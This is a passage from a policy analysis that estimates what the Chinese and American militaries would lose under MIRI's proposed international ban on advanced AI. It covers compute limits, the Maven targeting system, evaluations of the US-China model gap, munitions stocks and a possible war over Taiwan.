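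Other estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models that reach the same test score, adjusted for cheaper hardware. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher calculates a 60-fold gain from a weighted average but only a 16-fold gain from the median of the same data. Scher's own guess for the coming year is about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates can shift them nearly tenfold. Threefold therefore looks cautious, but nobody can be confident about the true figure.

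The choice of estimate matters a great deal over a ban that might last decades. If a given capability needs $g$ times less computing each year, a gap of a factor $F$ closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

years. Matching DeepSeek-R1 within the free limit of $10^{22}$ FLOP would take a 400-fold gain. Matching a model of $10^{26}$ FLOP within the strict limit of $10^{24}$ would take a 100-fold gain.

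| Gain per year | A free run matches DeepSeek-R1 | A run at the strict limit matches today's $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |

If the ban did not restrict research, the PLA could within a few years secretly train a model as good as R1 without breaking any rule. The capabilities the table lists as stopped would then start to become feasible too.

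The technical body could respond by lowering the limits at the same rate, but this would soon affect narrow AI. The free limit would drop below the $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP of the ship detector in less than five years at threefold a year, and in less than three at sixfold. At the slower rate, the 16-chip limit would be under one H100 after three years and below an ordinary home computer after five. Chips are also improving. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the gain in computing per dollar at 1.3-fold a year, which would raise the slower rate to almost fourfold. A ban would therefore have to restrict research in order to leave most military AI alone.

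A cap on training would slow some of this progress even if research continued. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also cites an accounting of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, in which all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at a modest level of performance but 29 times at a higher one. Researchers may also need large runs to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of computing to develop and validate. Small runs under a cap would therefore probably improve more slowly than the table suggests.

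Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps in efficiency than about the average rate of progress. They rely on a 2024 estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention during a ban could make the limits useless before anyone could change them.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The technical body decides which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Research on specific applications, including "robotics for specific tasks", remains unrestricted. PLA engineers could keep publishing papers on ship recognition and formation flying, but not on how to train a language model with a tenth of the computing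 power.

The draft's restriction on chip design may have the most noticeable effect on the PLA's weapons. Small drones can run larger models only if chips become more efficient. Under the draft, the PLA would have to rely for decades on the chips available when the agreement took effect, although factories could keep making them.

### A narrower ban and a wider one

Governments might agree to ban only superintelligence and allow other frontier models. The PLA would then lose very little at first. Chinese laboratories could keep training better models, which would benefit the PLA's cyber units and planners, until a model came too close to superintelligence.

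That line is hard to place for a narrower ban because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, and developers can only test a model's abilities once it exists. MIRI therefore recommends limits below today's frontier, even though its main aim is to prevent superintelligence rather than to freeze progress. Governments willing to take more risk could set the limit higher and test each new model. Under a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, for example, training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier table would use only 6% of the allowed computing. That limit would permit everything the table marks as stopped, at least for some years.

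A ban could also restrict more research. Article VIII of a related draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts both improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use" and research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The efficiency restriction could cover new ways to compress a general model to fit on a drone, which MIRI's version seems to permit.

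*International treaty for global compute caps* does mention military competition. Members of the treaty it proposes would promise to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has contained a similar promise about nuclear weapons since 1970, but the nuclear powers still have them.

The widest version would prohibit military AI along with advanced AI. Governments are far from agreeing to this. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years and has agreed on principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Meanwhile, armies have begun to use such weapons widely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*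 (2025) mentions an Estonian ground vehicle that can navigate by itself and has been used in combat in Ukraine. The paper proposes regulating AI-powered weapons by their technical behavior rather than their makers' intent.

The PLA would lose far more under a full ban on military AI than under MIRI's draft, because it would also lose the recognition software, the order-dispatch systems and the swarms. But counting chips could not enforce a full ban, because image recognizers take so little computing to train and run. A software update could also let a piloted drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks from the outside.

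Such a ban would also remove some software that protects civilians. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, describes systems that detect civilians or the markings on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack. To keep these systems, a treaty against all military AI would have to exempt them, although they rely on much the same image recognition as the software that finds targets.

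## What the United States military would give up

American planners relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, in the air campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Under a ban on advanced AI, Maven would keep running but would not get better models. How much the United States would lose depends on what Maven's AI does and how much of that AI comes from frontier models.

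### How Maven works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, an American data company, became the main contractor. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.

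Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label and selects the target. The software then ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The analyst picks one of them, sends the order and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand.

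The best public measure of the benefit comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a tenth of that saving in staff would be impressive. Most of the saving probably came from narrow AI and from having the data in one place, because Palantir did not announce until November 2024 that it would bring a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, to classified networks.

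### What the AI did in Iran

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI let planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

Most of the details come from unnamed sources. The Washington Post cited three people who said Maven helped supply and rank targets in real time (reprinted in The News International, 2026). The Decoder, summarizing several press reports, adds that the system gave coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

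Claude's role is less certain. The Decoder credits it with helping to generate about 1,000 ranked targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps Maven's other models and modules work together and makes them easier to use, but does not recommend targets. Defense One's account fits Maven's history better, since the software could already find targets and match weapons to them before Claude was added. But an anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If that is right, Claude did much more than make Maven easier to use. Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target, though a human who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may not examine each one closely.

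The number of strikes is only limited evidence of what the AI contributed. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but 13,000 in 38 days is an average of only 342 a day. Planners could prepare the opening list before the war, and after that the supply of aircraft, missiles or worthwhile targets probably limited the pace more than the software did. A better model would not have relieved those shortages. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* similarly describes the campaign as new in its scale and pace, rather than in its use of AI for targeting.

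There is also little evidence that Maven made the strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found none. An American cruise missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the town of Minab. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to a military base next door, and American intelligence had missed the fence that had separated the two since at least 2016. Defense One concludes that the military selected targets faster than it could check them. The mistake was at least ten years old and could have killed people in a slower campaign too, but staff would then have had more time to look at recent pictures.

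### What the Pentagon plans to do next

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the budget. He wants AI-enabled decisions to be the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for coordinating strikes. According to Defense One, the demand for technology that works with Maven is a sign that the Pentagon is carrying out at least parts of its AI Acceleration Strategy.

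Maven is also spreading beyond targeting. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps began a large expansion of its access to Maven on October 1. Other AI projects are smaller. During the Iran war, technical specialists sat with the staff of Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, and built prototypes of dozens of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

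The Pentagon, like the PLA, depends on companies for general-purpose models. Anthropic was the first to put a frontier model on classified networks, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to do the same. CSIS was unsure which of their models would become available in Maven.

In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office is now called the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not mark a technical milestone. Despite its name, the office could keep most of its present programs under a ban on superintelligence.

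### The gap in the best model

An American lead over China in AI can mean that American companies have the best model, that they have more chips to run models on, or that American forces use AI better. These leads differ in size, and a country can have one without the others.

In 2025 MIRI put China's best models about six months behind. Newer estimates vary widely, mainly because they use different tests.

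| Source | Date | Estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% between the top models |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | 12 points, 58 to 46 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the AI gap between the US and China has closed "almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) reports the index's figure as 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its figure from Bloomberg. Small percentages like these can hide a large difference, because many tests are now too easy to distinguish the best models.

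The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on the choice of tests. In an evaluation by CAISI (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, and eight months behind on the tests CAISI chose. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it chose its tests before seeing the results.

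CAISI also placed the models on a common scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so the ratio of their odds is

$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$$

If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving a task (odds of 9 to 1), DeepSeek has a 42% chance (odds of 0.72 to 1).

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found a similar effect in October when it revised its index so that private tests and tests with hidden answers made up 60% of it. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. The gap may have widened because the Chinese models had learned too much from public tests, or simply because the new tests are harder. In November the firm gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, 19 points above Kimi's October score.

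Most other estimates that give the lag in months range from three to nine. Epoch AI puts the average for Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, but it also found that the best open-weight models from any country trailed closed ones by only four months in early 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi matched an earlier American model within 93 days. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to nine months.

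Six or seven months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, so the lag has changed little since 2025. But it probably now represents a larger difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on an earlier version of Kimi, thezvi put that version's lag at about six months and remarked that "the months are denser now".

The evidence conflicts on how far China lags the United States in cyber operations. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote in November that nobody can still assume a six-month lag. But in their main example, Zhipu matched Mythos Preview in September, five months after the American model, which is nearly the same lag. Zhipu's result against the newer Mythos 5 in August points to a smaller gap.

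The most detailed comparison, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests a larger American lead. In this joint British and American test, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and completed it in six or seven. The models also had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi in none. The simulated network had no active defenders, so all of these results overstate what the models could do against a well-guarded target.

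### The gap in computing power

The American lead in computing power is larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15%. Its data covered only part of the world's chips, and Washington has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to the analysis that ChinaTechNews relays, American laboratories use their plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as they can, while Chinese ones economize. The economizing works to some extent, since CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

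For many military uses, neither side needs many chips. If 100,000 officers each asked a 100-billion-parameter model 50 questions a day and got 500-word answers, about 80 H100s could produce all 5 million daily answers, even at a tenth of their top speed. China has far more than that.

Agents need much more. In the simulated network attack, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. With the same 100-billion-parameter model, that takes

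$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{8} = 2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

or 2.3 days on one H100 at a tenth of its top speed. A military that wanted to make 10,000 such attempts a day would need about 23,000 H100s. More chips would therefore help the United States most in cyber operations, and very little in the kind of work that Maven does now.

The Pentagon can't freely use the country's chips, however. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power "one of our biggest challenges" in September, Harper reports. The Pentagon isn't allowed to train models on classified data in commercial data centers. It has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to build data centers that the government would own and contractors would run. It also wants computing power in the regions where it expects to fight, some of it in containers close to the troops. Until it has these,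 American forces will get little use from much of the country's lead in chips.

### The gap in military adoption

On the public record, the United States is well ahead in using military AI. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Wang and colleagues found no concrete case of the PLA using AI to speed up decisions, though Chinese secrecy may make the gap look larger than it is.

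This lead comes more from years of work on data and training than from having the best models. Maven took nine years to go from a new project to a program of record. Part of the delay was political, as *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported. The Pentagon has also moved responsibility for Maven between offices several times. In November 2026 it would not confirm who was running the program, and an anonymous source told Vincent that the previous director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

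The wider effort to connect the services has similar problems. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and did not track progress toward concrete goals. The services were duplicating one another's work, and restrictive rules, which a more capable model would not change, kept them from sharing data.

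Disputes with suppliers can also keep the military from using the best model. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which requires defense contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

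Trump's ban came hours before the bombing of Iran began, according to The Decoder, but the military kept using Claude. The Washington Post's sources said it would do so until it found a replacement, Responsible Statecraft reported. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Switching was difficult because each new model takes a lot of work to install on classified networks.

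The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of two designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

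A month later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index, so the Pentagon was in a legal fight with the company that made the highest-scoring model. OpenAI's best model was only one point behind, so the Pentagon could change suppliers without losing much capability once it had installed the new model. The PLA is less exposed to such disputes because its contractors can download open-weight models.

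Delays in installing models can cancel out a lead in developing them. Suppose China's best model is seven months behind, a PLA contractor needs three months to install it, and the Pentagon needs 12 months to clear a new American model for its secret networks. Chinese officers would then be using a model equivalent to the best American one of ten months ago, while American officers would be using one from a year ago. These delays are hypothetical. The doubling of Maven's users shows that the Pentagon can move quickly in a war, but seven months is a short time in military procurement.

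### What would stop and what would continue

MIRI's draft would affect American programs in much the same way as Chinese ones.

| American program or use | What it relies on | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's target recognition and weapon matching | Narrow AI and ordinary software | Continues, with retraining |
| Maven's assistants and document tools | Existing language models | Continues without new generations |
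| Links between the services' sensors and weapons | Networks and shared data | Continues |
| Transportation Command's apps | Mostly ordinary software and existing models | Continues |
| AI Arsenal | Chips in government data centers | Continues under monitoring, without the largest training runs |
| A new large model trained on classified data | A training run above the limit | Stops |
| Frontier models beyond today's from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX | Future training runs | Stops |
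| Cyber operations with more capable models than today's | Future general models | Stops |

The loss to Maven would be modest for several years. The Pentagon hasn't finished installing the models it can already get, and a ban would give it time to do so without a new version arriving every few months. Stanley says the Pentagon is already "really good" at tactical uses of AI, but not at connecting its supply chains well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. Much of that work is agreeing on data formats and writing software to link old systems, and existing models can help with both.

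AI Arsenal would lose more of its purpose. Its data centers could still run existing models on secret data and train small ones. But the Pentagon could not use the centers to train a large model on classified intelligence, and it would have to declare them to a body in which China has an equal voice.

The United States would give up the most in cyber operations. Its best models can already do things that Kimi K3 could not do in July, and its laboratories have the chips to run many copies of their successors. With more capable models, American forces might disable a Chinese command network early in a war over Taiwan. They could also use the models to find and repair flaws in American power grids and ports before the PLA exploited them.

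## Whether China would lose or gain relative to the United States

This section compares what the Chinese and American militaries would lose under a ban on advanced AI, assuming for now that both countries obey it and that people stay in control of whatever AI they build. People who accept both assumptions still disagree about which country would gain relative to the other, and some arithmetic helps show where their reasoning differs.

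### A formula for the relative cost

Let $C$ be the military benefit that China draws from AI and $U$ the benefit that the United States draws from it. Each has one value if the two countries keep racing and another under a ban. The relative cost to China is

$$R = (C_{\text{race}} - U_{\text{race}}) - (C_{\text{ban}} - U_{\text{ban}})$$

The ban weakens China relative to the United States if $R$ is positive and helps China if $R$ is negative. The table shows two worked cases. All its numbers are invented, and the points have no unit.

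| Case | $C_{\text{race}}$ | $U_{\text{race}}$ | $C_{\text{ban}}$ | $U_{\text{ban}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States stays ahead in the race | 60 | 80 | 30 | 35 | −15 |
| China catches up in the race | 80 | 80 | 30 | 35 | +5 |

$R$ is China's loss from the ban minus the American loss. If the United States would have stayed ahead without a ban, China loses 30 points under the ban, half of what AI would have given it, but gains relative to the United States, which loses 45. If China would have caught up, it loses 50 points, five more than the United States.

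With the other three numbers fixed, $R$ is zero when China would get 75 points from a race. A ban can therefore hurt China relative to the United States even if China would only have come close to the United States without overtaking it. Someone unsure which of the two cases is right can weight them by probability. If the chance that the United States stays ahead is $p$, the expected relative cost to China is $-15p + 5(1-p)$, so a ban favors China whenever $p$ is above 25%.

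The formula counts only AI. Suppose ships, missiles and geography give China a 10-point lead near Taiwan. If the United States stays ahead in an AI race, its 20-point AI lead puts it 10 points ahead overall. Under the ban, its AI lead is only 5 points, so China is 5 points ahead overall. In the middle of the Atlantic, where the United States might lead by 40 points without any AI, the ban would not change who is stronger.

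### Giving up the American lead

The simplest argument that a ban favors China is that China trails the United States in AI but leads it in producing weapons, and a ban would stop only the competition in AI. Scher and colleagues concede that one drawback of their own agreement is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

However, "cedes" is too strong for the early years of a ban. American companies would keep their better models and their chips, so at first the ban would only stop the American lead from growing.

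China might then narrow the gap by distillation. With approval, the draft permits up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on an old model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is enough for

$$\frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{11}$$

or 170 billion tokens of answers from an American model. The technical body could refuse approval, and American companies could limit who uses their models. But without new American models to chase, Chinese laboratories would be copying a target that had stopped moving.

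### The balance without AI

According to the consultancy report described by CBS News, the PLA spent an estimated $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion, or only 4%, more than the Pentagon. American forces also still use equipment bought during decades of higher spending. But the United States buys for commitments all over the world, while the PLA can prepare mainly for a war close to home.

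The trend is clearer at sea. In its 2024 report on China, the Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy and expected 435 by 2030. The US Navy has just under 300, although its ships are larger on average. In a slide that became public in 2023, US Navy intelligence estimated China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 230 times that of the United States. Most of that capacity is used for merchant ships, but the same yards could repair damaged warships in a long war.

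The Pentagon's 2024 report also estimated that China had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which can reach American bases from Japan to Guam. American forces need interceptors to defend those bases, and they fired many interceptors at Iranian missiles in spring 2026. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) relays the estimates for Patriot, THAAD, Tomahawk and the Precision Strike Missile in the table below. The other two rows are from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*.

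| Weapon | Main use | Share of the stock used against Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Air and missile defense | 45–61% (1,060–1,430 of about 2,330) |
| THAAD | Defense against ballistic missiles | 53–81% (190–290 of about 360) |
| SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6 | Air and missile defense from ships | About a third |
| Tomahawk | Striking land targets from ships and submarines | About a third (at least 1,000) |
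| JASSM | Striking land targets from aircraft | About a third |
| Precision Strike Missile | Striking land targets from trucks | About 45% |

At the end of the campaign, the United States had between 900 and 1,270 of its original Patriots. If defenders fire two at each incoming missile, that is enough for 450 to 635 missiles, or roughly a quarter to a third of the 1,800 in the Pentagon's count. These Patriots would also have to protect bases outside Asia. Most of the depleted weapons defend bases and ships or strike land targets, so the war with Iran probably weakened America's ability to protect its Pacific bases more than its ability to sink an invasion fleet.

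The shortage has already affected American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and that Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a lack of interceptors. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) reported in November that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short. The International Institute for Strategic Studies expects the most depleted stocks to take three years or more to recover. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) calls the period before they recover a "window of vulnerability".

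American planners hope to fill part of the gap with cheap weapons. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls these "precise mass" and recommends that the Pentagon buy them on a wartime footing for the next two years. Its best example is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that copies the design of Iran's Shahed-136. It costs $35,000, flies roughly 2,000 kilometers and has already been used in combat against Iran. A billion dollars would buy more than 28,000 of them.

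Other orders are also large. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* cites a plan for about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027 and a request for more than 27,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years. So far, much of this is only planned. By August 2026, the Pentagon had spent less than 10% of the precise mass money in Trump's 2025 budget law, according to Doshi and colleagues.

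MIRI's draft would not stop either country from building such weapons. It would make China's lead in production more important only by reducing the value of the American lead in AI, and the United States could still narrow the production gap by spending the money Congress has appropriated.

### The chance to leapfrog

PLA theorists have reason to see a ban as a loss, because it would block what may be the PLA's best way to overtake the United States. In 2021 Bassler and Noon found that Chinese military theorists saw AI as a rare opportunity for "leapfrog development", which means skipping a stage of technology in which a rival is strong and taking the lead in the next one. More recently, Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology quoted by Wang and colleagues, wrote that intelligentization should create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed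 countries.

Leapfrogging can work because a new weapon makes old ones less valuable, and the leader usually owns most of the old ones. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own fleet, which was the world's largest. Germany could then compete from an almost even start, but Britain kept its lead by building more dreadnoughts. The precedent is mixed for China, which has greater shipbuilding capacity than its rival, as Britain did, but whose rival reached the new technology first, as Germany's did.

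AI might also make up for the PLA's weak officers. Wang and colleagues single this out as a use of more advanced AI to watch for. Whether it would help China more than the United States depends on whether the software replaces an officer's judgment or relies on it.

Suppose Chinese officers make the right decision 60% of the time and American officers 80%. A system that decides correctly 90% of the time for either military would improve the Chinese result by 30 percentage points and the American result by 10. Suppose instead that the system suggests a better option in one case out of ten, and the officer has to recognize that it is better. If officers judge these suggestions as well as they make other decisions, the Chinese would gain 6 points and the Americans 8.

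Current decision-support software mostly relies on the officer, but a ban would probably stop software that could replace him in a campaign. The argument that AI could let China leapfrog the United States is therefore a stronger objection to a ban, from Beijing's perspective, than the PLA's current purchases suggest.

Better models might not help China gain on the United States, which would get them too. Bassler and Noon thought the two countries' efforts might end in parity, with the United States having a small edge because it leaves decisions to junior commanders. They also expected intelligentization to give the PLA a highly centralized command system, which would be an attractive target.

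Parity would be enough for the argument, though, because China would then score 80 and lose five points more than the United States under the ban. But so far China has not caught up in models and has shown little sign of adopting AI faster than the American military.

### What better models can't fix

Other specialists doubt that any technology will soon help the PLA much. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, writes that China's ability to turn its impressive equipment into combat power "remains far from proven". Heath thinks the PLA is still more concerned with keeping the party in power than with preparing for war, a view Tirk rejects. Jones and colleagues likewise warn that equipment and technology do not translate directly into effectiveness. Neither study is about a ban, but if they are right, the PLA would lose little by going without better AI models.

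Chinese experts' complaints support this. CSET's study of the obstacles to military AI drew on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, some by PLA officers. General models improved enormously after that, but the PLA researchers whose work Wang and colleagues read were still short of good data and trained users in 2024 and 2025.

Suppose a unit performs only as well as the weakest of three things: its model, its data and its training. A PLA unit that scores 60 for its model, 40 for data and 30 for training performs at 30. A model scoring 90 would leave it at 30, so a ban on that model would not weaken it. An American unit that scores 70 for its model, 85 for data and 80 for training performs at 70, and the same new model would raise it to 80.

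In this example, the United States loses 10 points under the ban and China loses none. People who think the PLA can't make good use of AI should therefore expect a ban to help China, unless they think the American military is equally limited. American forces do have trouble sharing data and installing new models, but they have used AI to plan a real war, so a ban could still affect them even if it changed little for the PLA.

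These limits matter less in some fields. A cyber unit works on code and networks rather than on scarce recordings of enemy submarines, and a few skilled people can use a better model immediately. Over time, more capable models might also help overcome the limits. Poor data and training are good reasons to expect a small effect in the next few years, but much weaker reasons to expect a small effect from a ban that lasts for decades.

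### Decisive military advantage

AI has so far been one source of military strength among several, but some people expect it to outweigh all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the term "decisive military advantage" for the advantage superintelligence would give a country over those without it. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

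Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue from this that the United States and its allies should stay ahead. But if they are right about the prize, a ban would be a favor to China, because it would spare the side likelier to lose. Suppose the United States has a 75% chance of getting superintelligence first, China has the other 25%, and the winner gains a 200-point lead. China's expected position in a race is then

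$$0.25 \times 200 - 0.75 \times 200 = -100$$

If China would be only 5 points behind under a ban, it would gain 95 points relative to the United States, far more than in the case where the United States merely stays ahead. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. An American government might still prefer the ban, because it would also remove a one-in-four chance that China dominates the United States.

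Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, then ask what that would require. One condition is a sudden leap, because if AI improves military power gradually, other countries can follow and keep rough parity. For example, if a country with a six-month lead needs two years to turn a superintelligence's designs into working weapons, its rival will have its own superintelligence for the last 18 months of that time. A short lead is most likely to matter in cyber operations, which need no factories.

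Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that this is very unlikely. He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying all its nuclear weapons.

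China's arsenal is much larger. If an attacker could stop each of 600 warheads with 99% reliability, six would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them would be about 0.2%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need 99.98% reliability per warhead. This calculation ignores the possibility that a single flaw in the Chinese command system could disable many warheads at once. Fearon answers that a country can cut its nuclear command system off from outside networks. It can also choose its moves by flipping coins, which no intelligence can predict, or smuggle weapons into the enemy's cities in advance. The attacker also can't rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions.

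He also points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it, and that a military then has to make thousands of small decisions before it can use the swarm. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory's breakthrough would quickly become a military one, although a capable enough AI might speed up production and the decisions too.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquering China but less so about defending Taiwan. An American AI that helped sink an invasion fleet would not threaten Beijing's survival, so China's nuclear weapons would do little to deter the United States from using it. China could threaten nuclear war over a failed landing, but that would be much less believable than a threat to avenge an attack on its cities. Superintelligence could therefore decide a war over Taiwan, which is the war the PLA most wants to be able to win, even if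 it fell well short of giving the United States a decisive advantage over China.

If one country were about to gain a decisive advantage, it might never get to use it. Katzke and Futerman expect the trailing country to consider attacking the leading country's data centers and chip factories first. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, notes that what leaders believe about AI can matter more than what it can do. Chinese leaders who expected the United States to win a race for that advantage would have good reason to want a ban, even if Fearon is right that they have little to fear.

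### A war over Taiwan

The two sides would need AI for different tasks, which a tally of gains and losses doesn't show. To take Taiwan, the PLA would have to carry an army across the strait, supply it under fire and keep American forces away, while Taiwan and the United States would mainly have to sink ships.

| Task | AI it depends on | Who benefits if better AI never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an invasion fleet in the strait | Existing image recognizers | Neither |
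| Finding carriers and mobile launchers among decoys | Existing recognizers, but future models to see through new deceptions | The United States and Taiwan |
| Loading, moving and supplying the landing force | Ordinary planning software | Neither |
| Coordinating the PLA's services when the plan fails | Probably future general models | The United States and Taiwan |
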